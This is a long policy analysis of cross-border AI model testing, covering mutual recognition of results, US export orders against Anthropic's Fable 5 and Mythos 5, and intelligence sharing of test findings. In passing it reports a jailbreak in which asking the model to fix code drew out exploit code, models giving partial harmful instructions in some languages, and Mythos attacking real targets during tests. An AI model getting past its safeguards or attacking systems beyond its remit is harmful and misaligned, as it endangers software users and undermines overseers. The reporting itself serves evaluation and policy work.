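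But members accept certificates only up to a limited level of assurance. The Common Criteria have seven standard levels, which describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, keeping level 4 only where they had agreed a detailed common specification for that type of product. They wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce. The AI institutes had a similar problem reproducing results with school maths.

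At level 2, evaluators study a description of the product's design, test the product and try fairly simple attacks. The manufacturer does not have to show them source code until level 4. If a German laboratory certifies a product at level 5, the American government generally has to recognise the work only up to level 2. A member may also reject a certificate if the product will protect classified information.

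States have practical reasons to do the deepest evaluations themselves. To test equipment that guards state secrets, evaluators have to attack it with the best techniques available, and an intelligence agency won't want to teach those to thirty governments. The testers might also find a flaw that their own spies would like to use, so a foreign government couldn't be sure that a clean report was complete. And if the evaluation is wrong, the state using the equipment bears most of the damage. But trust can raise the limit, as it did when a smaller group of European countries agreed to recognise each other's certificates for smart cards at much higher levels.

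For AI, this suggests that governments could accept each other's results on public question sets with automatic scoring, and perhaps on whether a model refuses harmful requests in a particular language. They are much less likely to accept a foreign government's findings on whether a model can break into a military network or help build a nerve agent. These are also the tests that require versions of the model without safeguards. Recognition would therefore spare a company many easy-to-run tests but leave it with the most sensitive ones. It could still reduce the number of sensitive tests, because probably only a few of the eleven testers envisaged at Bletchley have the staff to do them well, and the others might accept a certificate instead.

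A certificate for AI would also need a pass mark. Under the Common Criteria, a product either meets its written requirements or doesn't. The joint American and British tests of 2024 gave no pass or fail result, and Stanciuc notes that the Paris Call set no shared risk limits. Until governments agree on what a model must not do, or which safeguards it must have, one government has little to certify for the others to accept.

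Models can also change during testing, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, so a certificate for an early version could be out of date before launch.

### Relying on another government's judgement

The main objection to a single test is that every government relying on it misses whatever the tester failed to look for. In the second joint exercise, models answering in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu or Kiswahili sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, according to Vij and colleagues. An American team testing only in English would have missed this. With a single test, a company that learns which attacks the lead evaluator favours may also strengthen its safeguards against those and neglect others, even without meaning to cheat.

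Supporters can reply that one lead evaluator need not do all the work. Singapore ran the tests in that exercise, but native speakers in other countries judged many of the answers. An agreement could also let each recipient repeat a random sample of the tests.

This reply is convincing for language but much less so for hacking. The three teams in 2024 did not learn why their maths scores differed until they had exchanged code and logs, but the logs of a hacking test can contain working attacks on real software. The more a recipient can check, the more the tester has to reveal, which reduces the arrangement's advantage over letting the recipient run its own test.

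A government that relies on another's tests also depends on that government's politics. The lead evaluator for American models would almost certainly be American. Under a recognition agreement, an administration as reluctant to share as the White House was in September 2026 could delay a report or leave out a finding, and its ally might never know.

NIST's history would give an ally reason to ask for more than assurances. In 2014, NIST removed a random-number generator from its cryptographic recommendations because many experts suspected that the NSA had designed it with a back door. Some software makers had used the generator in their products after NIST endorsed it. Nothing suggests that CAISI has ever altered a result for the NSA.

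The agreement could protect the ally by giving the lead evaluator a fixed number of days to deliver its report, after which the ally could test the model itself. This would work against a slow evaluator, but probably not against a White House determined to keep the model in the United States.

An international body would be more neutral. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). But it would need staff and secure computers that it doesn't yet have, and the US would have to let American companies hand over their models. It would also have to deal with Chinese developers, and American officials would be very unlikely to accept a certificate from Beijing for a Chinese model.

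The objection is weakest for countries that can't test a frontier model's most dangerous abilities. If they reject a foreign government's test, they have to rely mostly on the developer's own account, which is also incomplete. Britain would give up much more by accepting an American test in place of its own, because AISI can run such tests.

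## When foreign testing counts as an export

AISI can test an American model only if US law allows the developer to share it. For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The department relied on export rules written mainly for goods, software and technical know-how. Lawyers still disagree about whether those rules cover someone who types questions into a model running on the developer's own servers.

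### Exports, releases and licences

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. Sending an item out of the United States is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it to a new user within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer.

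A company can also export something without sending it abroad. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a firm that shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in Texas is treated as having exported them to Canada. Foreign persons include organisations incorporated abroad, but not US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

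Many exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. When a company applies for a licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application along with BIS.

An is-informed letter is much faster. BIS uses it to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a named item. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. The US Department of Justice says that wilfully violating the export regulations, or an order under them, is a crime.

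### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its general-use version, Fable 5, on Tuesday, 9 June. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter didn't cover.

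Anthropic had already shown Fable 5 to the US government. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test the model and approved its release. If so, letting the US government test first did little to protect Anthropic from an export order three days after launch.

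Lutnick justified the restrictions by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. But he gave no facts to support the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

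Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found the technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

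According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the more specific evidence, although the company had an obvious interest in the result.

The two reasons are compatible, because a jailbreak that worked for Amazon would also work for Chinese intelligence officers, who could have signed up for Fable 5 under false names. This explains the restriction on Mythos 5 less well, because that model had fewer safeguards to bypass and only selected partners could use it.

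Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, but outsiders still don't know what evidence Lutnick had. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to him two days later. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked which technical evaluations had supported the decision, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted.

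Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered little of this when he testified in July. He told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI made such assessments for the Commerce Department, according to S&P Global (2026). But by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have been more worried before it saw the improvements, but no published assessment shows this.

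### The partial release and the withdrawal

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, which also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. A British engineer at an American company on the list could therefore use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

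He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for their research.

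Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about its other American and foreign partners, even though the withdrawal letter had removed the need for a licence to export either model. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that the letter expressly covered deemed exports too. Foreign partners were therefore waiting for an informal agreement, not a licence. AISI was in the same position in September, because ONCD's request to withhold new models from AISI was not a licence rule either.

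### Whether AISI lost access

AISI had finished its pre-deployment tests of both models before the June letter arrived, but it almost certainly lost access to them afterwards. The letter applied to all foreign nationals, with no exception for allied governments, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let AISI keep using them. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the models were unavailable worldwide and did not mention any exception for AISI.

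The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore British access. It was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. That report concerns British users in general, so a private arrangement for AISI is still possible, but there is no public sign of one.

AISI had Mythos 5 again by late July, when the model attacked real targets during AISI's tests, so AISI was without it for at most about six weeks. During that time, AISI could still use Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't affect, and it presumably kept its earlier results.

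The interruption probably harmed follow-up work most. AISI could not have run the jailbreak Amazon found on Fable 5 or checked Anthropic's fix, and Anthropic's account of the new filter mentions no government tester except CAISI. One peer said in the Lords debate that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch. If so, it would have been well placed to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

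Allied governments were probably not among the trusted partners either. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, described the partners as more than 100 American companies and institutions. Anthropic called them US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, mentioned US firms and government agencies.

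Allies had hoped for wider access, and representatives of several countries discussed it with Lutnick at the G7 summit in France in mid-June. A diplomatic source said the "trusted partners" could be countries or companies, The Jerusalem Post reported. Less than two weeks after the summit, Lutnick approved a list, and no allied government is known to be on it.

In response to the episode, a paper from the University of Surrey recommended that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This makes sense for AISI, because its agreement with Anthropic could not override an American export order. A guarantee from the US government would at least bind the party that issues such orders, although a later administration might abandon it.

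### Is using a hosted model an export?

A model's weights are the easiest thing to classify as an export, because sending them to London is much like sending a copy of a program. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers them the best fit for export law. Access to a hosted model is harder to classify, because the user sends a question and gets an answer while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

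BIS had long treated this kind of service as outside its rules. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which found that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. BIS still had the opinions on its website in June. It also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release, because the technology must actually be revealed.

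Commerce could reply that a hosted model reveals more than ordinary software does, because a Chinese company could train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic had itself warned that competitors were doing this, which makes the risk harder for the company to dismiss.

*Harvard Law Review* answers with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of imitating a model shouldn't be enough to trigger the rule. This is a good argument against treating every query as a release of the model. It is less convincing when someone is copying the model on a large scale, because that person is extracting much of what makes it valuable.

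The government's other argument is that a model's answers could themselves be controlled exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, and they already control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helps someone build or use such a tool could therefore be controlled technology. The developer would then be exporting the answer, whether or not it had released the model.

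This argument could justify blocking some answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. Most people use models for tasks unrelated to controlled cyber tools, such as drafting letters or fixing ordinary programs. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, a point the two sides disputed.

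The argument that a model's answers can themselves be exports applies more strongly to an evaluator than to an ordinary customer. AISI asks for the most dangerous answers, often from versions of the model without filters. Its testers could receive controlled information even if BIS is right that access to a hosted model is not normally an export.

The legal powers Lutnick cited are also in dispute. One was the regulation on military intelligence, which applies to a set list of countries, including China and Russia, but he used it to restrict people from every country. The other was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this second power before, and the House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation process the section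 requires. Kessler testified that is-informed letters don't necessarily need the agency review that a licence does, but this doesn't fully answer the members' question, which was about a different legal power.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring foreign remote access to controlled American technology under export law. Critics can also argue that the bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power. However, legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, so the bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power.

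On balance, the critics have the better case on ordinary access to hosted models, mainly because the government would have to abandon BIS's published interpretation. Before the letter's text was public, Rozenshtein wrote that the order had a "facially plausible" legal framework, but that is a modest standard, and he doubted that remote use was an export.

### Why the question is still open

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that the company had lost access to Fable 5 and that some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported Legion's arguments that the department had exceeded its legal authority and that no existing export category covered access to a model in the cloud. The government withdrew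 the restrictions a week later, which left the court with much less reason to rule on them.

In November, BIS issued a new rule on remote access that covers chips but not models. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on remote access without overturning it.

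The same rule formally removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025, and the Trump administration had never enforced it. The removal makes it easier to export weights in general, but the government can still send another letter about a particular model.

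A developer is unlikely to ignore such a letter and hope to win in court. Anthropic complied with the June letter within hours, despite publicly disagreeing with it. Kessler also warned in his testimony that BIS could restrict the spread of models whose developers don't follow the June executive order, S&P Global reported. A legally weak letter can therefore still stop a foreign test for at least the first few weeks, and a test before launch rarely lasts longer.

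### A version with fewer safeguards for London

Suppose a US developer wants AISI to test a new model for hacking ability, with its cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's London team includes a British citizen, an American, an Indian citizen who is a permanent resident of Britain, and a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The developer's lawyers should first check whether a letter or licence condition already covers the model. They then need to know exactly what the team will receive.

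| What the team receives | If no letter covers the model | If a letter like June's is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model on US servers | Probably no licence, but attack code could be an exception | Licence, unless a court rules otherwise |
| Documents or code explaining the safeguards | Depends on whether the content is controlled | Unclear, since the June letter named only the models |
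| The weights | An export, but probably no licence for Britain | Licence |

The middle column follows from BIS's long-standing view of hosted software. To stay within it, the developer should keep the model on American servers, prevent AISI from downloading it, and not give AISI its source code or a software key. If the developer copied the weights to a British data centre to make the test run faster, it would be exporting them, even if AISI's staff never accessed them.

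Switching off the safeguards doesn't turn a hosted service into an export of the model, but it makes the team more likely to receive working attack code, which could itself be controlled. The lawyers should ask the technical staff what the tests are likely to produce and compare that with the existing controls on cyber tools. They could also ask BIS for a written opinion, but a test like AISI's four-day one in November might be over before BIS replied.

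The team members' nationalities matter if the team will receive controlled technology, such as restricted source code. Export rules would treat the Indian citizen as British, because permanent residency counts. Showing the technology to the Chinese citizen could count as a re-export to China, even though everyone is in London. The regulations make exceptions for some regular employees. The developer might ask AISI to assign somebody else to that part of the work. If the team only sends queries and receives nothing controlled, nationality shouldn't matter under BIS's usual view.

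If a letter like June's is in force, the developer would have to apply for a licence or ask for an exemption even if the Chinese tester were replaced or the whole team were American, because the letter also covered sending the models outside the United States, and AISI is itself a foreign body. The wording of the 26 June letter could serve as a model, since it exempted the listed organisations together with their foreign employees. If AISI were on such a list, the government could cover the whole mixed team without approving each person.

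The lawyers also need to ask who else will see the results. AISI has agreed to share information with Canada about frontier models. Sending a Canadian colleague a general description of the model's abilities is unlikely to count as a re-export, but sending controlled attack code might. A connection with GCHQ would not by itself bring the test under the military-intelligence rule, because that rule doesn't cover Britain.

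Finally, the developer should plan for a letter that arrives halfway through the test. It can give AISI separate accounts, so that it can close them and keep the model running for everyone the letter doesn't cover. It would have been very hard for Anthropic to sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality in 90 minutes, but a developer can disconnect one institute in London almost immediately. The contract with AISI can also let the developer suspend access without penalty if US law requires it.

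## Whether test results reach foreign intelligence services

Even when export law lets AISI test a model, the developer can't see who reads the results. AISI works with Britain's intelligence agencies and has hired from them, and GCHQ and the NSA have shared intelligence since the 1940s. How much this should worry a developer depends first on what the test produced. An unpatched flaw in a common router could be useful to an intelligence agency for years, while a score on a general reasoning test would be of little use.

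### What a spy could use

No agency publishes a price list, so the ranking in this table is partly guesswork.

| What a test can yield | Value to an intelligence agency | How long the value lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model without its safeguards | Very high | Months, until similar models are public |
| An unknown flaw in widely used software | High | Until the maker fixes it and users update |
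| Ways past the model's own safeguards | Moderate | Days to months, until the developer fixes them |
| Early knowledge of what the model can do | Usually low | Weeks, until launch |

Use of the model ranks first because a model that is good at hacking can keep finding more flaws, while a single flaw gets a spy into only one product. The NSA's trials of Mythos against Chinese and Russian systems suggest that agencies agree. The advantage shrinks as open-weight models catch up. Based on AISI's estimate of how far they lag, exclusive use of a restricted model is most valuable for about half a year.

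A software flaw can stay useful for longer. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 programs that exploited previously unknown flaws. They estimated that such a flaw stayed secret for almost seven years on average, and that outsiders would find and disclose only about 6% of a typical stockpile within a year. But people found those flaws without today's AI models. If one company's model can find a flaw, another company's model can probably find it some months later, so an agency can no longer expect a flaw to stay secret for seven years.

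An allied agency has less need for jailbreaks, because it may be able to get a model with fewer safeguards openly. Jailbreaks would be more useful to a hostile agency using the public version under a false name. Early knowledge of a model's abilities matters mainly when the jump in ability is large, as it was with Mythos Preview, because a government that learns of it before others can start patching earlier.

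Weaknesses in encryption can outlast all of these. A spy who recorded a foreign ministry's encrypted messages in 2020 might be able to read them in 2030, even if the ministry had since changed its encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA believes adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

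The best-documented test result of this kind came from the developers' own testing. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company's researchers, working independently on tests of unreleased models, had discovered that some cryptographic methods used to secure internet traffic are open to attack. Because the problem is mathematical, a software update to one product won't solve it, and the remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers as well as conventional ones.

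The companies haven't broken encryption in practice, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a statement by the NSA, CISA and ONCD that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that exploiting the discovery would remain "the domain of national security" and that he didn't expect criminals to manage it, which implies that the likely users are states.

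The companies had published less dangerous work of the same kind. In July, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how Claude Mythos Preview had helped find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. This time the companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

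Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and mention no other government in their statement. VandeHei adds that Google also told the NSA and CAISI about progress in this area, though to a lesser extent. Private conversations between the administration and the companies had begun in the summer, according to VandeHei, and the matter stayed secret for months.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports Whitehouse as saying that the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so information about findings by American AI companies reached a foreign intelligence agency without any known involvement by AISI. A developer would not have prevented this by denying AISI access.

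It is less clear how much the British learned. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, so either his staff had seen enough to check it or they trusted the NSA's judgement. A warning to replace a certain type of encryption is far less useful to a codebreaker than the method for attacking it.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand may well have received the same warning, because the five countries cooperate closely, but there is no public confirmation. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also recommended a rapid move to quantum-safe encryption, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026), but it could have based that on the NSA's press release alone. There is no public sign that anyone briefed ENISA or the EU AI Office in advance. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) quotes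 the chief executive of Cloudflare, an American internet company, as saying that it did get a private briefing. The American government, or the companies, therefore trusted at least one private firm with something that many allied governments may not have known.

*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and American security clearances for people in the industry who do such sensitive work. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements.

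If a developer could not show AISI's testers a significant code-breaking result until the NSA had seen it, AISI might have to leave code-breaking out of its tests. Sam Altman accepted much of the principle, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. But he described encryption as a special case, and the same rule would be much harder to justify for tests of biology or deception.

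### The routes, link by link

The usual worry is that a finding passes from AISI to GCHQ and then to the other Five Eyes countries. The table shows how much public evidence there is for each link, and for the American and European alternatives.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AISI to the NCSC | Documented as a working relationship, plausible for unpublished findings | AISI names the NCSC as a partner, and the NCSC issued advice alongside AISI's GPT-6.2 Astra results |
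| NCSC to the rest of GCHQ | Plausible | They are one organisation |
| GCHQ to Five Eyes partners | Documented for intelligence, plausible for AI test results | The UKUSA Agreement and joint cyber warnings |
| AISI to CAISI | Documented | AISI sent its first Claude 3.5 Sonnet results in 2024 |
| CAISI to the NSA and other US agencies | Documented | The TRAINS taskforce, and NSA help with tests of o1 |
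| NSA to the NCSC | Documented | The cryptography warning of 2026 |
| AISI letting GCHQ use a developer's model | Unsupported | No public case |
| EU AI Office or ENISA to a member state's spies | Unsupported | No public case |

The best-documented route from AISI to an intelligence agency outside Britain therefore goes through CAISI, a civilian body, to the NSA, which belongs to the developer's home government. American officials have little basis for objecting to that on grounds of secrecy, but the developer might object if it had wanted to show the NSA less than it showed AISI.

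Within the United States, intelligence agencies may learn of findings directly. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, so an NSA specialist may be present when the model finds a flaw. The White House was open about its plans to involve the intelligence agencies. The Information reported that ONCD had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in advance on an executive order that would let intelligence agencies review models before release. VandeHei describes the NSA's role as "like a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the agency occasionally delays model releases.

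American findings can also go abroad. CAISI has its own agreement with AISI, and the NSA can send a report directly to GCHQ. The NSA probably sent the cryptography warning to the NCSC, although Whitehouse mentioned only a US partner and CAISI also knew about the research.

The evidence that GCHQ passes test results to the other Five Eyes partners is mostly circumstantial. In June 2026 the partners warned in a joint statement that attacks using frontier AI could threaten national defence within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The five governments evidently compare assessments, but the statement named no company, and officials could have written it from published research. Britain agreed in October 2026 to share information on frontier models with Canada, which is stronger evidence of intent, though nobody has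 disclosed what the two countries have exchanged.

### What originator control covers

Originator control is the rule that a recipient needs the supplier's consent to pass intelligence on. It works through instructions written on documents, which American agencies mark ORCON. Whitehouse may have been following this rule when he told journalists that questions about who made the cryptographic discovery were "for NSA".

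The rule fails if officials share information without including the instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, Canadian police gave American agencies files on Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without written restrictions on their use. The United States deported him to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian inquiry concluded in 2006 that the Americans had very probably relied on the Canadian information when they decided to deport him.

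Courts can also override the rule against disclosing another country's intelligence without its consent. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish a summary of American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former detainee at Guantánamo Bay. The foreign secretary had argued that publication would breach the rule and damage intelligence sharing, but his case was weakened because much of the substance had already come out in an American court. Such rulings are rare, so a developer's test results are unlikely to be published this way.

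This system is poorly suited to company information, because the originator is the state that wrote the report, not the company that supplied the information. American intelligence agencies have a separate marking, PROPIN, for information that a company supplied as a trade secret. If an NSA officer applies it to a developer's account of its safeguards, colleagues know to handle the document with more care. But the marking is an instruction to officials, and the developer will rarely find out whether anyone applied it.

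GCHQ could also write a new report that included the finding but left out the company's name and trade secrets. That would protect the developer's reputation, but if the finding were a flaw in someone else's router, the report would be just as useful for spying.

### Keeping a software flaw secret or reporting it

An intelligence agency that learns of an unknown software flaw can tell the software's maker, which protects its users, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret until it learned that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting it. The agency then reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it against computers that still lacked the fix, disrupting about a third of NHS trusts in England.

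In November 2017 the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat and notifies the other agencies, which have five working days to object. If they can't agree, a board from ten departments and agencies decides. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a seat, as do the CIA and the Defense Department. The board weighs the danger to users against the flaw's value for intelligence and policing, and considers the effects on companies and foreign relations. If it chooses disclosure, the government should tell the product's maker within seven working days where possible. Every year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

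In November 2018, GCHQ published its own process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. The process presumes that flaws should be disclosed. A panel of technical experts looks at each flaw first, harder cases go to a board, and a committee under the head of the NCSC oversees the system. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year. GCHQ therefore decides whether to disclose flaws that it might want to keep, although the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, has a strong interest in getting them fixed.

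Both governments say they usually disclose the software flaws they find. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Software makers had already fixed some of the remaining 9%, but the percentage doesn't show whether that 9% were the most dangerous flaws. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a serious flaw in older versions of Windows.

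Each process also makes an exception for partners. Under the American rules, agreements with partners may restrict what the government can do with a flaw. The agency that receives such a flaw records it internally and reports it to the board's chair, and a classified annex sets out the details. GCHQ exempts flaws that a partner put through a similar review before sharing them.

Suppose an unreleased American model finds an unknown flaw in a popular American router during an AISI test. AISI could tell the router's maker the same day. GCHQ's published process covers how the intelligence agencies handle flaws, and it doesn't obviously require a science ministry to ask their permission before reporting one. If AISI tells the maker first, the flaw will lose most of its value to spies once customers install the fix.

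AISI might instead tell the NCSC, to help protect British networks. GCHQ would then decide whether to disclose the flaw, and probably would. If it kept the flaw secret and shared it with the NSA on condition of secrecy, the American exception could apply. The NSA would then know about a flaw that an American model had found in an American product, and the usual agencies might never vote on whether to tell the manufacturer. This is unlikely, but the published rules allow it.

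The developer can make this even less likely. When AISI tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer may have a log of the attack and can itself report the flaw to the router's maker, so no agency could rely on keeping the flaw secret. This protection disappears if the tester has the weights or has required the developer to switch off the logs, as the European Commission may.

The cryptography findings don't fit this procedure well, because no single manufacturer can repair a mathematical weakness. But the American rules also allow partial disclosure, including telling allied governments at a classified level and publishing ways to reduce the risk without revealing the flaw. The US government did something very similar in December, when it told the NCSC in secret and the public in general terms. The NCSC then endorsed the American advice without identifying the weakness. Neither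 government has said whether it used its formal process.

### Source-code reviews in Russia and Britain

Software companies have faced the same worry for years. In June 2017 Reuters reported that Cisco, IBM, SAP and other Western companies had let Russian authorities inspect the source code of security products before approving them for sale. Russia said it was looking for back doors. Its security service, the FSB, took part in some reviews, and private laboratories did others. Symantec had stopped cooperating because it doubted that one laboratory was independent enough of the Russian state.

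That October, Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had allowed a review of ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect intrusions into its networks. Echelon, a company with ties to the Russian military, had done the review for a Russian defence agency. HPE said the reviewers worked under supervision at one of its sites outside Russia and couldn't take any code away. Echelon's head said he had to report flaws to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the manufacturer and getting its permission.

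Reuters found no hack that had resulted from the reviews. American security experts and former officials still thought the reviews were dangerous, because a hostile reviewer might spot a flaw in the code and use it years later without leaving any sign of how they found it. Misuse of AI test results would be hard to trace for the same reason.

Congress responded in August 2018 with section 1655 of the annual defence act, which requires the Pentagon's technology suppliers to disclose some foreign reviews of their code. Suppliers must disclose reviews by any foreign government if the product was developed specially for the Pentagon. For commercial products, they must disclose reviews by governments listed as cybersecurity risks, and any obligation to let a foreign government review the source code as a condition of selling to it. The Pentagon did not propose detailed rules until November 2024.

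An ordinary AISI test would almost certainly fall outside this law. Somebody who types questions into a model isn't reviewing its source code, AISI doesn't make testing a condition of any sale, and Britain is very unlikely to be on a list of risky countries. But a developer that let AISI inspect the code of a model built specially for the Pentagon would have to report it, even though Britain is an ally.

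The EU is a harder case because the AI Office can demand source code. But section 1655 covers conditions that a foreign government attaches to its own purchases, while the AI Act applies to anyone who sells in Europe. It is also unclear whether section 1655 would treat the EU as a foreign government, or a model's weights as code. Even if it did, the company could still allow the review but would have to disclose it, and the Pentagon could then ask for measures to reduce the risk.

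Britain's reviews of products from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, are closer to AI testing, because an intelligence agency supervised the reviewers. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to have its products examined for the British market. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. GCHQ oversaw the work, and the NCSC later took over that role.

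The centre's work was useful to Britain and somewhat embarrassing for Huawei. In March 2019 its oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in the company's software engineering. The NCSC did not blame these defects on the Chinese state. The examiners had also struggled to confirm that the code they inspected matched the software running in British networks. AI testers have a similar problem when a developer sends them an early version of a model and launches a different one.

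In 2019 the centre found a nationally significant flaw. Huawei fixed it, and the board reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Despite Huawei's cooperation, in July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions had made the security of its future products hard to judge.

There is no public evidence that GCHQ kept a flaw from the centre for its own use, but few people outside GCHQ would have been able to tell if it had.

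### What refusing AISI would prevent

No AI institute is publicly known to have leaked a developer's confidential information to an intelligence service or anyone else. This is mildly reassuring, but institutes have tested unreleased models only since 2024. The lack of known leaks also doesn't rule out official transfers from AISI to GCHQ, which neither side would normally announce.

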